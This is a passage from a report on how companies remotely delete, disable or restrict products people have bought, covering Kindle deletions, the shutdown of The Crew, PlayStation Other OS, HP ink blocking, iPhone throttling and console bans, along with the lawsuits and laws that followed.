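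Neither settlement removes the lock. A new controller still will not work until the owner logs in to Deere's software and installs a file from Deere. The owner can now do this without a dealer, but still depends on Deere to keep the service running and price it fairly.

### Early use of the new tool

Deere meets most of these duties through Operations Center PRO Service, which it launched in 2025, before either settlement. At $195 a year per machine, the service cost owners with 16 or fewer machines less than the first year of the old Customer Service ADVISOR, and it also let them reprogram controllers. Deere has since added temporary emissions overrides during repairs, according to *New John Deere Tools Give Farmers More Repair Control* (Martin, 2026).

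PRO Service had about a thousand daily users after a year, according to a Wired report by Boone Ashworth that Tsai quotes. Ashworth compared this with the 1.8 million American farms and thought Deere was struggling to interest its customers. The comparison is too harsh, because most farms are not Deere repair customers and a farmer opens the tool only when something needs attention. If a typical subscriber used it ten days a year, a thousand daily users would mean about 36,500 subscribers, compared with roughly 200,000 members of the class. That would be a fair start, but Deere's figure does not show how many subscribers made a repair they would once have taken to a dealer.

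Ashworth also found that PRO Service helps less with a fault nobody has seen before, because Deere must first verify the problem and publish a solution. Under the FTC order, owners can search the published solutions and phone Deere's support centre, but Deere does not have to share what its dealers and engineers tell each other while working out a solution.

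## Kindle deletions and other purchases that disappeared

Deere's customers kept their tractors even when they could not repair them, but sellers of e-books and online games can take away the purchase itself. A seller can delete an e-book remotely, and an online game stops working when the seller shuts down the servers it depends on. Amazon deleted two novels from customers' Kindles in 2009, and the game publisher Ubisoft made one of its racing games unplayable in 2024 for everyone who had bought it.

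### The Orwell deletions

On 16 July 2009 Amazon began removing George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles. A company that did not hold the rights had put these editions in Amazon's store, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to pay $150,000 over Kindle eating Orwell -- and teen's homework* (2009). Amazon withdrew them from sale, refunded buyers and deleted the copies over the wireless connection that had delivered them.

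Two customers described the deletions in a 2009 lawsuit, *Gawronski et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. Antoine Bruguier of California had bought *Nineteen Eighty-Four* for $3.20 in April. On the afternoon of 16 July, Amazon emailed him to confirm a refund he had not requested. Just before midnight, it emailed again, mentioning "a problem" with the book and saying that his Kindle would remove it once he turned on the wireless. He replied that he liked the book and wanted to keep it, but customer service told him it could do nothing more. Amazon did not tell him until late on 17 July that it had lacked the right to sell the book. He asked for a properly licensed edition and received a form letter.

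The deletion happened only when the device connected, so a Kindle with its wireless off would have kept its copy. Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old student in Michigan, had already read about the deletions when he switched his Kindle on four days later. It opened at the page he had reached, and moments later the book disappeared. He had bought the book for 99 cents for summer homework and made many notes in it. The notes survived in a separate file but no longer pointed to any passage, so a reminder to use "this paragraph" in an essay was useless.

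The refund did not cover Gawronski's loss. By the end of July the available Kindle edition cost $9.99, ten times what he had paid, and he had to redo his notes.

Amazon had a reason to act because it could not keep selling an edition that infringed copyright. But a bookshop that had unknowingly sold pirated paperbacks would have had to settle with the rights holder, and could not have collected the books from customers' homes. The complaint quoted the technology writer David Pogue, who compared Amazon to a bookseller that takes books from people's nightstands at night and leaves a cheque. Amazon could have solved its legal problem by replacing the copies with a licensed edition at its own expense, rather than taking them from customers.

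Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, apologised on the Kindle forum on 23 July and called the company's solution "stupid, thoughtless and painfully out of line with our principles". Users there seemed largely to accept the apology, according to eWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Suit, but Will Other Issues Follow?* (2009).

### Gawronski v. Amazon

Gawronski and Bruguier sued on 30 July in the federal court in Seattle, where Amazon is based. They alleged that Amazon had broken its contract, violated federal computer-crime law by accessing their devices without authority, interfered with their property (pleaded as both trespass and conversion), and deceived consumers under Washington state law. They also asked the court to declare that Amazon had no right to delete purchases.

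The contract claim looks the strongest. Amazon's terms gave buyers the right to keep "a permanent copy" of a book and read it as often as they liked. ADP won its case against the farm dealer Farrell because its licence allowed it to switch off the software, whereas Amazon's terms promised nearly the opposite. EFF, a digital rights group, also thought the deletion had apparently breached Amazon's terms. Amazon could have pointed out that the same clause described the books as licensed, or argued that it could not grant a licence to a book it had no right to sell. The second argument would have required admitting that it had taken money for something it could not provide.

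Damages were a harder problem for the plaintiffs, because few readers had lost more than the price of a book. They tried to solve this by suing on behalf of everyone in the United States who had ever owned a Kindle, arguing that a Kindle is worth less if Amazon can delete its books. Amazon had never told buyers it could do this, although it had reportedly deleted some Harry Potter and Ayn Rand books earlier in 2009.

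In early September Amazon offered affected customers their book back, with their notes, or $30. iTWire reported that the plaintiffs still believed they had a case but saw only a slim chance of getting more than Amazon had already given. They settled later that month. Amazon paid their lawyers $150,000, and the lead firm promised its share to charity.

Amazon also promised not to delete or change books on Kindles bought and used in the United States, except in four situations, which TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* quotes from the agreement:

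- The user agrees to it.
- The user asks for a refund, or the payment fails.
- A court or regulator orders it.
- It is reasonably necessary to protect the user, the device or the network, for example from malicious code hidden in a book.

The promise does not cover apps and other software, blogs, or anything that the publisher means to replace with newer versions.

None of the four exceptions would have allowed the Orwell deletions. No court had ordered them, the customers had paid and had not consented, and an unauthorised edition does not harm a Kindle. Under the settlement, a rights holder who wants copies removed must get an order first. The fourth exception is the loosest because Amazon first decides what is necessary, but an owner can dispute whether that decision was reasonable.

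EFF had called on Amazon to disable the deletion feature permanently and to treat books as sold, not licensed, but Amazon kept both the feature and the licence. The journalist Farhad Manjoo, whom the complaint also quoted, had warned that a government could force a company that had such a power to use it. The exception for court and regulatory orders leaves that possible.

No court decided whether the deletions were lawful. Coughenour (2009) dismissed *Gawronski et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* on 7 October, noting that the plaintiffs had never asked to certify a class and that the settlement purported to bind only the named parties. Other Kindle owners therefore kept whatever claims they had, but they might struggle to enforce Amazon's promise because they were not parties to it.

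The contract claim has also become harder to repeat because Amazon later removed the words "permanent copy" from its terms. In February 2025, Amazon stopped letting customers download Kindle books to a computer and copy them to the device by cable, which did not require the device's wireless connection.

Microsoft met much less resistance when it withdrew customers' e-books in 2019. It closed its e-book store and warned customers about three months ahead that their books would stop working. It refunded every purchase in full and gave a $25 credit to anyone who had made notes. Readers complained, but Microsoft compensated them before anyone had to sue.

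### The word "buy"

Online stores usually put the word "buy" on the button but describe the purchase as a licence in their terms. Some customers argued that this was deceptive even if the seller had not yet taken anything away.

In *Andino v. Apple* (2021), David Andino sued over the "Buy" button in Apple's iTunes store, which let customers either buy a film or rent it for less. Apple said he had not been harmed, because the loss of his purchases was only a possibility. Judge John Mendez of the federal court for the Eastern District of California disagreed, because the alleged harm happened at the time of purchase, when Andino paid too much or bought something he otherwise would not have. Apple also argued that no reasonable customer would expect purchases to stay on iTunes indefinitely, but the judge thought it plausible that people would expect to keep access to something they had bought.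 Like the early ruling against Deere, this one only allowed the case to continue.

Amanda Caudel had brought a similar case against Amazon in the same court in 2020, over films on Prime Video. Amazon replied that its terms explained the limits of the licence, that customers are bound by terms they have not read, and that every video she had bought was still available.

Research supports the judge's view of what customers expect. For *What We Buy When We "Buy Now"* (2017), Aaron Perzanowski and Chris Jay Hoofnagle surveyed nearly 1,300 online shoppers. A high proportion wrongly believed that buying a digital copy gave them the same rights to use it and pass it on as buying a physical copy. A short, plain-language notice on the product page made this mistake much less common.

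California adopted much the same remedy in a 2024 law, AB 2426, which took effect in January 2025. It bars sellers of digital goods such as films, books and games from using "buy", "purchase" or a similar word unless they tell the customer that they are getting a licence. The seller must either have the customer acknowledge this, after showing them the licence's restrictions and telling them that access may end if the seller loses its rights to the work, or state it clearly before each sale with a link to the full terms. The law exempts subscriptions, free goods and anything the seller cannot take back, such as a file the customer can download and use offline permanently.

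Steam, the largest store for PC games, began telling customers in October 2024 that a purchase grants them a licence. GOG, a smaller rival, responded by advertising that nobody could take away the offline installers for its games.

AB 2426 targets deception but does not stop a seller that displays the notice from ending access. The seller need not say when that might happen or how likely it is. The notice may even help the seller in court, because a customer who saw it would struggle to claim to have been misled about ownership.

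### The shutdown of The Crew

Ubisoft released The Crew, a racing game set across the United States, in 2014. The game had to connect to Ubisoft's servers even when people played alone. Ubisoft announced the closure in December 2023 and switched the servers off on 31 March 2024. This made both installed copies and discs useless without Ubisoft deleting any files. In April, players found that Ubisoft had also withdrawn the game's licence from their accounts.

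American players filed a class action in November 2024, claiming that Ubisoft had led them to think they were buying the game. Ubisoft answered that they had bought a licence and got what they paid for. In its request to dismiss the case, quoted by Insider Gaming, it argued that customers were "explicitly notified" at the time of purchase that they were buying a licence.

The players then produced photographs of the packaging, which showed that the activation code expired in 2099, according to Gamepressure's *Lawsuit against Ubisoft's shutdown of The Crew has an update*. An expiry date on a code tells the buyer how long they have to redeem it, so Ubisoft could fairly say that it made no promise about servers. But a buyer who saw 2099 on the box would not have guessed that the game would last only ten years.

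The parties reached a proposed settlement. The notice, Sacramento County Superior Court's *Cassell, et al. v. Ubisoft, Inc*, describes a $2 million fund for anyone in the United States who bought the game or its extras. Each claimant could choose $7 in cash or a $15 credit for Ubisoft's store. Ubisoft also set aside up to $1 million for lawyers' fees, administration and the three lead plaintiffs. The company admitted nothing, and the court did not rule on who was right. It scheduled a hearing on final approval for 13 November 2026.

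Seven dollars is little for a game that cost about $60 when new, though many people bought it for much less and some had played it for years. The settlement also left undecided one plaintiff's claim about Crew Credits, an in-game currency that players could buy. The plaintiff argued that closing the game made unspent credits expire, in breach of a federal law that limits expiry dates on gift cards. If a court accepted that argument, a publisher that had sold virtual currency would have to deal with the unspent balances before closing a game.

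In France, the consumer association UFC-Que Choisir sued Ubisoft on 31 March 2026, two years to the day after the shutdown of The Crew. It accuses the company of misleading buyers about the permanence of their purchase and of using unfair contract terms, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *UFC-Que Choisir Takes Ubisoft To French Court Over the Crew Shutdown* (2026). The association wants the court in Créteil, near Paris, to strike out terms that let publishers close games without warning or recourse, PC Gamer's *France's 'leading consumer association,' backed by Stop Killing Games, sues Ubisoft* reports. It is not trying to bring the game back. A judgment would be useful beyond this game because the American settlement settled no legal question.

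By then, a group of modders had already revived The Crew, in 2025, without Ubisoft's involvement. That same year, Ubisoft added an offline mode to the sequel, The Crew 2, which suggests that it could have done something similar for the first game, though perhaps not cheaply, since that game was ten years old.

### Stop Killing Games

Ross Scott, who makes online videos about games, started the Stop Killing Games campaign in April 2024 in response to the shutdown. Its main effort was a European citizens' initiative, a petition that the European Commission must answer if at least a million EU citizens sign it and it meets minimum numbers in seven member states. The initiative, "Stop Destroying Videogames", collected 1,294,188 verified signatures, according to TechSpot's *Stop Killing Games lost its biggest battle despite 1.3 million signatures*, and the European Commission (2026) confirmed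 that it had met the minimum in 24 states.

The organisers wanted a law requiring publishers to leave a game playable when they stop supporting it. They did not ask publishers to run servers forever or to give up any intellectual property. They also told EU officials that the law should cover only games not yet developed, which would let publishers plan for the end of support while designing the game.

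The European Commission refused on 16 June 2026 in its *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative*. It largely accepted the industry's reasons and said that such a law would be disproportionate.

### The publishers' case

Publishers argue that many modern games are built around their servers, which match players with opponents, catch cheats, store progress and run events. Making such a game work without the servers could mean rebuilding large parts of it. The game may also contain cars, music or software that the publisher licensed for a limited time. If players run their own servers, there may be no one to moderate them or fix security holes, and the publisher's name is still on the game. Publishers also say that they sell licences, and that businesses are normally free to stop offering a service. The Commission was also concerned about cost, and cited a survey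 in which 26 per cent of European game developers had been laid off within a year.

These arguments are strong for a large multiplayer game and weak for some others. The Commission noted that certain games, particularly single-player ones, connect only to check that the copy is genuine. Removing that check is much less work than rebuilding an online world. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued that games with only this check could easily stay playable because they need no continuing support.

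The licensing argument is also weaker than it seems, because an expired licence stops a publisher from selling new copies but does not usually force it to disable old ones. Publishers routinely withdraw racing games from sale when their car and music licences expire, but people who already own them can usually keep playing. Microsoft did this with Forza Horizon 4 in December 2024.

Cost is the better objection, especially for small studios. But the Commission found that smaller studios' games tend to remain playable, while mobile games and those built around constant updates are more likely to disappear. The duty would therefore fall mostly on the games that are hardest to convert. Limiting it to future games would reduce the cost, though publishers would still have to pay for end-of-life work that earns them nothing.

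### Refunds in place of access

The Commission said existing EU law protects players. Publishers must tell buyers how long the contract lasts and how it can end, and a clause that lets them close a game without a clear reason or reasonable notice may count as an unfair term. If a publisher ends a game sooner than buyers could reasonably expect, buyers can claim back part of the price, including what they spent inside the game and any unused virtual currency.

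If a game costs €50 and comes with five years of service, and the publisher closes it after four, the buyer can claim €10 for the missing year. Most games have no stated term, however, so the refund depends on what a buyer could reasonably expect given the type of game, how the publisher marketed it and how long it had been running. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet interpreted these rules. A player of a ten-year-old game such as The Crew might well get nothing, and few people would go to court to seek a refund.

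This approach also lets publishers easily reduce what they owe. If a publisher tells buyers before the sale that it guarantees only two years, they can hardly claim they expected five. Telling them is fairer than saying nothing, and a short guarantee might reduce sales, but the game still disappears. BEUC told the Commission that most players who complain want to keep their game, not get money back.

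The Commission promised talks with publishers and consumer groups, to begin by the end of 2026, on a voluntary code of conduct for closing games, rather than a law. It also planned to report by then on how the directive on digital content is working. EGDF, the federation of European game developers, welcomed the idea of a code, provided that it suits small companies. It also wants the code to help pass closed games on to museums and archives. The British government had already said in 2025 that it had no plans to change consumer law on disabled games.

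### California's bill on closed games

California came closer to a binding rule. In February 2026 Chris Ward, a member of the State Assembly, introduced AB 1921, the Protect Our Games Act. Engadget's *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote* explains that publishers would have had to give players 60 days' notice, together with a way to get a refund or to carry on playing. A publisher could avoid full refunds by allowing players to use private servers, for example. The bill left out subscription and free-to-play games. Four different rules, two of them in force, would treat a closed online game like this:

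| Rule | Duty at the time of sale | Duty when the game closes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's AB 2426, in force | Tell the buyer it is a licence, if the seller uses the word "buy" | None |
| EU consumer law, in force | State how long the contract lasts and how it can end | Partial refund if the game ends sooner than buyers could reasonably expect |
| California's AB 1921, failed in committee | None added | 60 days' notice, and either a full refund or a way to keep playing |
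| The citizens' initiative, refused | None added | Leave the game playable |

A full refund looks too generous for someone who has played a game for ten years, and the EU's partial refund fits the loss better. But a full refund may have been useful, because a publisher facing thousands of $60 claims would have a strong reason to release an offline version. Without any such law, the publisher of MultiVersus, a fighting game that closed in 2025, released an update that let players keep playing offline if they had logged in during its last few months.

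The Entertainment Software Association, which represents large publishers including Ubisoft, opposed the bill, arguing that digital games are licensed to players, not owned by them. Moritz Katzner, one of the campaign's organisers, replied in Gaming Amigos that the bill "does not require perpetual server support".

The Assembly passed the bill 43 to 16, but it failed in a Senate committee on 29 June, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA AB1921* (2026). Four senators voted for it, three voted against and four abstained, which left it short of a majority of the committee's 11 members. A campaign volunteer quoted by Engadget blamed the association's lobbyist and said the campaign had got that far with no paid staff or in-person lobbying. The campaign plans to reintroduce the bill in California's next session with its own lobbyists, introduce versions in other states, and possibly seek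 a federal law.

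## Consoles and printers that lost functions or were banned

When a game's servers close, the console can still play other games. Sony, HP and Apple used updates to remove or slow functions of the device itself, and owners sued all three. Console makers have also banned individual machines from their online services, usually because someone had used them with pirated games. A ban can harm an owner as much as an update that removes functions, but bans have led to far fewer lawsuits.

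### Sony removes "Other OS"

Sony's PlayStation 3, launched in 2006, had a feature called Other OS that let owners install a second operating system, such as Linux, and use the console as a computer. Few players used it, but researchers did, and the US Air Force bought the consoles as cheap computers. Sony left the feature out of the slimmer model it released in September 2009, but assured owners of older consoles that they would keep it. In January 2010 the programmer George Hotz announced that he had used Other OS to get past part of the console's security.

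Sony's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010), posted on 28 March, announced that an update on 1 April would disable Other OS "due to security concerns". Owners who refused the update would lose access to the PlayStation Network, Sony's online service, and would be unable to play games and Blu-ray films that needed the new firmware. Owners who accepted it would lose access to anything they had stored in the Linux part of the hard drive, so they had to back it up first.

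The post drew 7,437 comments, many of them angry. Some described a European owner who had persuaded Amazon to refund £84, about a fifth of the console's price, while he kept the machine. He had cited the EU's 1999 directive on consumer goods, which made the seller responsible if a product did not match its description. The refund was worth about $130 at the time, more than any ordinary American owner received after eight years in court.

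### Why the judge dismissed the case

American owners filed seven lawsuits within three months, and the Northern District of California combined them as *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation*. Judge Richard Seeborg dismissed the case in 2011.

The owners argued that a manufacturer cannot take away a basic feature after selling the product. They said it was as if Toyota had disabled the batteries in its hybrid cars and made drivers rely on petrol. Seeborg thought it was more as if Toyota had advertised its hybrids with access to a driving park that had no speed limit, and later admitted only owners who let it disable the battery. A driver who refused would miss the park but still have a working hybrid. Similarly, owners who refused Sony's update still had a console that ran Linux and played their existing games, and Sony had never promised to keep its network open to them.

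This comparison understates what owners lost by refusing the update. A driving park is an extra, whereas people buy a console largely to play games that come out later, and new games could require the update. Seeborg mentioned this loss but gave it little weight. He acknowledged that the choice may have been difficult and that Sony's decision may have hurt customer loyalty, but he found nothing unlawful in it.

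### The claims that survived the appeal

The Ninth Circuit revived some of the claims in *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2014), paying more attention to what Sony had told people before they bought the console.

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sony broke an express warranty | Dismissed | Sony's "ten-year" statements were about the console, not Other OS, and its licence warned that updates might remove functions |
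| The console was unfit for its ordinary purpose | Dismissed | The owners had not alleged that running a second system was an ordinary use of a console |
| Sony never intended to sell what it advertised | Dismissed | The owners alleged that Sony could remove the feature, not that it had planned to |
| Sony broke into owners' computers | Dismissed | Owners had installed the update themselves |
| Sony's advertising was misleading | Revived | Buyers said they had paid extra for a console that offered both Other OS and online play |
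| Sony's conduct was unfair | Revived | Owners could not avoid losing one function or the other |

In two of these rulings, the judges treated the owners' choice to install Sony's update differently. On the intrusion claim, they reasoned that owners who pressed "install" had let Sony in voluntarily, but on the unfairness claim, they reasoned that those owners had no reasonable way to avoid harm because refusing the update meant losing the network. The rulings are compatible because a person can consent to an update and still have been misled about the product years earlier.

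The owners had alleged that Sony promoted Other OS to set the PlayStation apart from the Wii and the Xbox, which made it hard for them to argue that the feature was an ordinary part of any console.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it only let the surviving claims continue. Sony could still have argued at trial that few buyers had cared about Other OS.

### A rejected settlement and a better one

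Under the first settlement in *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation*, Sony would have paid $55 to people who had used Other OS and $9 to others who had relied on the feature or lost something through the update. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California refused to approve it in 2017.

About 10 million of the older consoles had been sold in the United States, but only 11,300 people had filed claims. Owners had about six weeks to find proof of a purchase made six to ten years earlier. Those who wanted the $55 also had to prove they had used Linux, and the administrator rejected about a quarter of these claims. Many rejected claimants had submitted documents about Yellow Dog Linux, a free download that came with no receipt. The judge also found part of the process circular, because Sony had emailed owners from its own database of consoles and then asked them to prove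 they had owned one.

The figures in the judge's order imply that Sony would have paid claimants only about $176,000 in total. Their lawyers valued their own work at millions of dollars but gave her little to support that figure.

Sony argued that few people had been harmed. Lawyers said that about 40,000 people had not installed the update and that Sony had received 620 enquiries or complaints about it. The judge had no evidence for either figure. The comments under Sony's announcement suggest that 620 was a poor measure of how many people minded, although some commenters posted more than once.

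The second settlement created a $3.75 million fund that would pay each claimant up to $65. Gonzalez Rogers approved it on 8 June 2018 in the Northern District of California's *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2018). The lawyers received $1.25 million and the five named owners $3,500 each, leaving about $2.48 million before administrative costs, enough to pay about 38,000 people the full $65. GameTyrant, a small gaming site, reported cheques for $10.07 in *Other OS Settlement Checks Have Arrived*. If that figure is right, as many as 246,000 people may have claimed, roughly twenty times the number in the first round, and the judge's doubts about the original claims process look justified.

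### HP printers that reject other makers' ink

HP makes much of its profit from the ink it sells for its printers. Enrique Lores, then its chief executive, said in 2024 that a customer who doesn't use HP's supplies is a bad investment. Other companies' cartridges can cost 25 to 75 per cent less, according to the complaint summarised in *So v. HP, Inc* (N.D. Cal. 2022).

Each cartridge has a chip that identifies it to the printer. HP uses firmware it calls "dynamic security" to change how the printer checks this chip. A cartridge with another company's chip may therefore work for months and then fail after an update. The Lexmark cartridges described earlier were different because their rule was fixed at the factory.

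On 13 September 2016, Richard San Miguel's HP printer stopped and displayed a message telling him to replace his "damaged" cartridges, with a link to HP's ink shop. Many other owners had the same problem that week. HP apologised on 28 September for communicating badly, and in October it offered an optional update to reverse the one that had caused the problem. Some owners said the second update did not work, and one of them bought a Canon printer instead.

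In *San Miguel et al v. HP Inc* (2018), Judge Edward Davila of the Northern District of California let some of the printer owners' claims proceed. Federal computer-crime law has separate offences for accessing a computer without permission and for sending it code that deliberately causes damage without permission. The owners had conceded that HP was allowed to update their printers, so Davila dismissed the claims that depended on unauthorised access. He allowed the damage claim because someone who accepts updates has not necessarily agreed to one that disables the product. He also allowed a claim for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with another person's belongings.

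HP objected that these laws were meant for hackers. Davila thought this argument had "considerable merit" under California's computer-crime statute, but he found its wording too broad to dismiss all of those claims at that stage. He rejected the argument that HP had promised on the box that other makers' ink would work, but found the false error messages enough to support a deception claim because they had led some people to buy new cartridges or a new printer. HP settled for $1.5 million and agreed not to restore dynamic security on the affected models.

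### HP adds a warning

By the next dispute, *Parziale v. HP, Inc* (Northern District of California, 2020), HP had begun to warn customers on its product page that cartridges with other companies' chips might stop working. Judge Davila decided that the buyer had been on notice and dismissed the claims. The law firm Morrison & Foerster's *Avoiding Claims Under The Computer Fraud And Abuse Act* (2020) presented the ruling as a lesson for other companies that send out updates.

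In November 2020 another HP update blocked toner in some laser printers. One owner, Mobile Emergency Housing, had paid $52.49 for a full set of another brand's toner. After the update, it paid HP $71.68 for a single black cartridge. HP pointed to warnings on its website, but the owners said they had never visited those pages. In the Northern District of California's *Mobile Emergency Housing Corp. v. HP, Inc* (2021), Judge Susan van Keulen declined to treat the warnings as an absolute bar to the owners' claims. Law Street Media's *Plaintiffs Largely Prevail in HP Printer Firmware Class Action Dismissal Opinion* reported that the consumer-protection claims went ahead, along with the intrusion claims that did not depend on access without consent.

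In December 2023 the court let the printer owners sue as a class only for changes in HP's conduct, not for damages. The resulting settlement paid nothing to customers other than the three plaintiffs. TechSpot's *HP settles lawsuit over ink blocking printer update* reported that the plaintiffs received $5,000 each and their lawyers $725,000.

HP's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) covers 21 printer models. For one year, owners who receive an update notice can decline any update containing dynamic security, and HP must tell them that it will "block cartridges that previously worked". For four of the models, the promise lasts four years. Most of the terms begin with "continue", so HP mainly agreed to keep doing what it already did. The court approved the settlement in March 2025, so the one-year promises probably ended in spring 2026. Class members can still sue for money on their own,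 but few will do so over a $70 cartridge.

Henry So sued HP in 2022 over updates that blocked other makers' ink in its printers. Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed his fraud claims, with permission to rewrite them, because he had not seen any misleading statement by HP before buying. To claim concealment, he would have to show that HP already planned the updates when he bought the printer, and that the ability to use other makers' ink was central to how the printer worked. The same ruling, covered in Law Street Media's *Court Directs Plaintiffs to Replead Most Claims*, also rejected the federal intrusion claim because So had not alleged the $5,000 of loss that the law requires.

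European regulators have mostly treated printer makers' limits on other companies' cartridges as a disclosure problem. Italy's competition authority fined HP €10 million in 2020 for not telling buyers clearly about its limits.

### Apple's slower iPhones

Apple had a better reason than HP for its update but paid far more for not fully explaining it. An iPhone with an aging battery may shut off without warning because the battery can't supply enough power when the processor is working hard. In January 2017 Apple released an update that limited the processor's speed on some phones with worn batteries. Apple said the update reduced unexpected shutdowns but didn't say that it did so by slowing the phone.

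In December 2017 John Poole, who developed a widely used speed test, published results showing that many older iPhones ran well below their original speed. Two days later Apple confirmed that its software slowed phones with worn batteries. It soon apologised, cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29, and later added a setting that let owners turn the slowdown off.

Some owners would have chosen a slower phone over one that shut off during a call. But an owner who didn't know why the phone had slowed might have spent several hundred dollars on a new iPhone when a new battery would have restored the old one's speed. Apple would have gained from that mistake, whatever its motive for the update.

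The American lawsuits went to Judge Davila, who let claims of computer intrusion and trespass proceed. In 2020 Apple agreed to pay between $310 million and $500 million, or about $25 per phone, with more per phone if few people claimed. The Ninth Circuit sent the deal back in 2022 because Davila had begun by presuming it was fair. He approved it again in 2023, and owners received about $92 per claim in January 2024. Apple also paid $113 million to settle with more than 30 US states, and France fined it €25 million for failing to tell owners about the slowdown. In 2023 Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal allowed a separate collective claim over the same update to proceed.

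Trespass claims can also cover a function that stops working without an update. Owners of older iPhones alleged that Apple deliberately let a security certificate expire in 2014, which ended FaceTime video calls on phones running older software. In *Grace v. Apple, Inc.* (2019), Judge Lucy Koh of the Northern District of California refused to decide their trespass claim in Apple's favour without a trial. Apple settled for $18 million the following year.

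### What owners knew before the update

The intrusion claims mostly turned on whether owners knew what an update would do.

| Change | Warning before purchase | Warning before the change | Intrusion claim | Money for owners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlayStation 3, 2010 | Licence said updates might remove functions, while advertising promoted Other OS | Yes, with the effects listed | Dismissed | From a $3.75 million fund |
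| HP ink, 2016 | None alleged | None | Survived in part | From a $1.5 million fund |
| HP ink, 2019 | On the product page | Only the product page | Dismissed | None from the ruling |
| HP toner, 2020 | On web pages the buyers said they had not seen | None, according to the owners | Survived in part | None |
| iPhone, 2017 | None | Apple mentioned shutdowns but not speed | Survived | At least $310 million |

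Sony disclosed what its update would remove but still had to pay, because it had advertised the feature earlier. The complaint against Apple did not depend on advertising, because customers objected to a change they had not known they were accepting. A company that warns buyers when they buy and again before the update is hard to sue, even if it removes something they wanted.

Class-wide payments don't closely match each owner's loss. A PlayStation owner who could no longer use the console as a computer received perhaps $10, while an iPhone owner who might never have noticed the slowdown received $92. The number of phones, the risk to Apple at trial and the number of people who claimed affected the iPhone payment.

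The stated reason for removing a feature mattered less to courts than to owners. Sony cited security, which is also one of the four reasons Amazon may still delete a Kindle book, but neither of the main Sony rulings depended on whether that reason was genuine. Several people commenting on Sony's post complained that the company was punishing honest Linux users for what pirates might do.

### Microsoft's Xbox bans

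In November 2009, around the release of the game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, Microsoft banned many Xbox 360 consoles from Xbox Live, its online service. Press estimates ranged from 600,000 to a million. Microsoft said only that the bans affected a small share of the service's roughly 20 million members.

Microsoft banned Xbox consoles after detecting that they had been modified to play pirated discs. The ban applied to the console, so its owner could still sign in to the same account on another Xbox. Banned consoles still played discs offline, but owners reported that the machines could no longer install games on their hard drives.

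The law firm AbingtonIP advertised for clients to bring a class action. It suggested that Microsoft had delayed the bans until players had bought the new game and paid for subscriptions they could no longer use on those consoles. The effort led to no ruling against Microsoft.

Seeborg's reasoning about Sony two years later shows why such a case would have been difficult. If a company has no general duty to keep its network open to a console, it can set conditions for access, and Microsoft's terms already prohibited modified consoles. Prepaid subscriptions were a better basis for a claim. Seeborg noted that PlayStation owners who had paid Sony in advance for online services might have a right to a refund whether or not the update was lawful.

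The bans also affected people who had not modified a console. Banned consoles soon appeared on resale sites, and a buyer could not tell from the outside that a console would never go online again.

### Nintendo's Switch 2

In May 2025, a month before it released the $450 Switch 2, Nintendo revised its American user agreement. The new version prohibited copying games, bypassing security and modifying the console. If a user broke these rules, the agreement on its face allowed Nintendo to make the account services or the device "permanently unusable in whole or in part".

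The European agreement warned only that unauthorised use of a digital product might make that product unusable, meaning the game or other software, not the console. Nintendo did not explain the difference, but EU rules on unfair contract terms would make it hard to enforce a standard clause that lets a company permanently disable a consumer's hardware.

The bans that players reported after the launch were less severe than the American agreement allowed. Nintendo cut consoles off from its online services after detecting the MIG Switch, a cartridge that can hold copies of many games. Some owners said they had used it only for games they had bought. The banned consoles still started and played ordinary cartridges.

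The owner of a banned Switch 2 can't play online, buy from Nintendo's shop or download updates. Some boxed games are sold as "game-key cards", which let the owner download the game but don't contain it, so newly bought ones don't work on a banned console.

Nintendo banned one player after he used second-hand Switch games from Facebook Marketplace. Each game card has its own identifier. If a previous owner copied the card and the copy is still in use, Nintendo may see the same identifier on two consoles and mistake the honest buyer for a pirate. Nintendo lifted the ban after he sent photographs of the cards and the seller's listing. Other players complained about buying consoles that Nintendo had already banned, including one from a Walmart store that had apparently resold a returned machine.

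These cases show that Nintendo can correct a mistake, but the customer had to supply the proof. Someone who paid cash for a used game and kept no record would have had little to send. Nintendo can at least reverse a mistaken ban, but it might not be able to restore a bricked console.

In 2025, Procon-SP, the consumer protection agency of the Brazilian state of São Paulo, sent Nintendo of America a notice arguing that a clause in the agreement allowing the company to disable a console remotely was abusive under Brazil's consumer code. The agency asked Nintendo to change the terms without waiting for a Brazilian owner to lose a console. An American court would be less likely to hear a complaint at that point, since a person normally has to show some harm before suing.

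Nintendo's revised agreement also sends most disputes with American owners to private arbitration and rules out class actions, unless the owner opts out in writing within 30 days. Sony added a similar term to its network agreement in September 2011, while the Other OS case was still under way. These terms would make a lawsuit like that one much harder to bring now.

### Why bans for piracy and cheating met less resistance

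The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about unfairness in the Sony case helps explain the difference. The court asked, among other things, whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the harm. Xbox owners can avoid a ban for playing pirated discs by not modifying their consoles, but PlayStation owners could not avoid Sony's update, which applied to everyone with an older console, whatever they had used Linux for.

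Other customers also gain from some bans. Cheating spoils an online match for the other players, many of whom want the company to remove cheaters and complain when it is slow. Piracy is less visible to them, but few feel they have lost anything when Microsoft bans someone for it. By contrast, PlayStation owners could see no direct benefit when another owner lost Linux, and HP's customers gained nothing obvious when another customer's cheap ink stopped working.

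Bans also usually leave the hardware working, and the company can cite a continuing service that it pays to run. Drivers made a similar distinction when they paid for driver assistance but objected to paying for a seat heater already installed in the car.

The lack of protest is weaker evidence of approval than it looks, though, because people who have pirated games have good reasons not to complain publicly or explain themselves to a judge, and arbitration clauses keep other disputes out of public view. The complaints that attracted sympathy came from people who had broken no rule, such as the buyer of used games and the Walmart customer. A maker could prevent some such complaints by letting shoppers check a console's serial number before they pay, as the American mobile industry does for phones reported lost or stolen.

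## Machines disabled across borders

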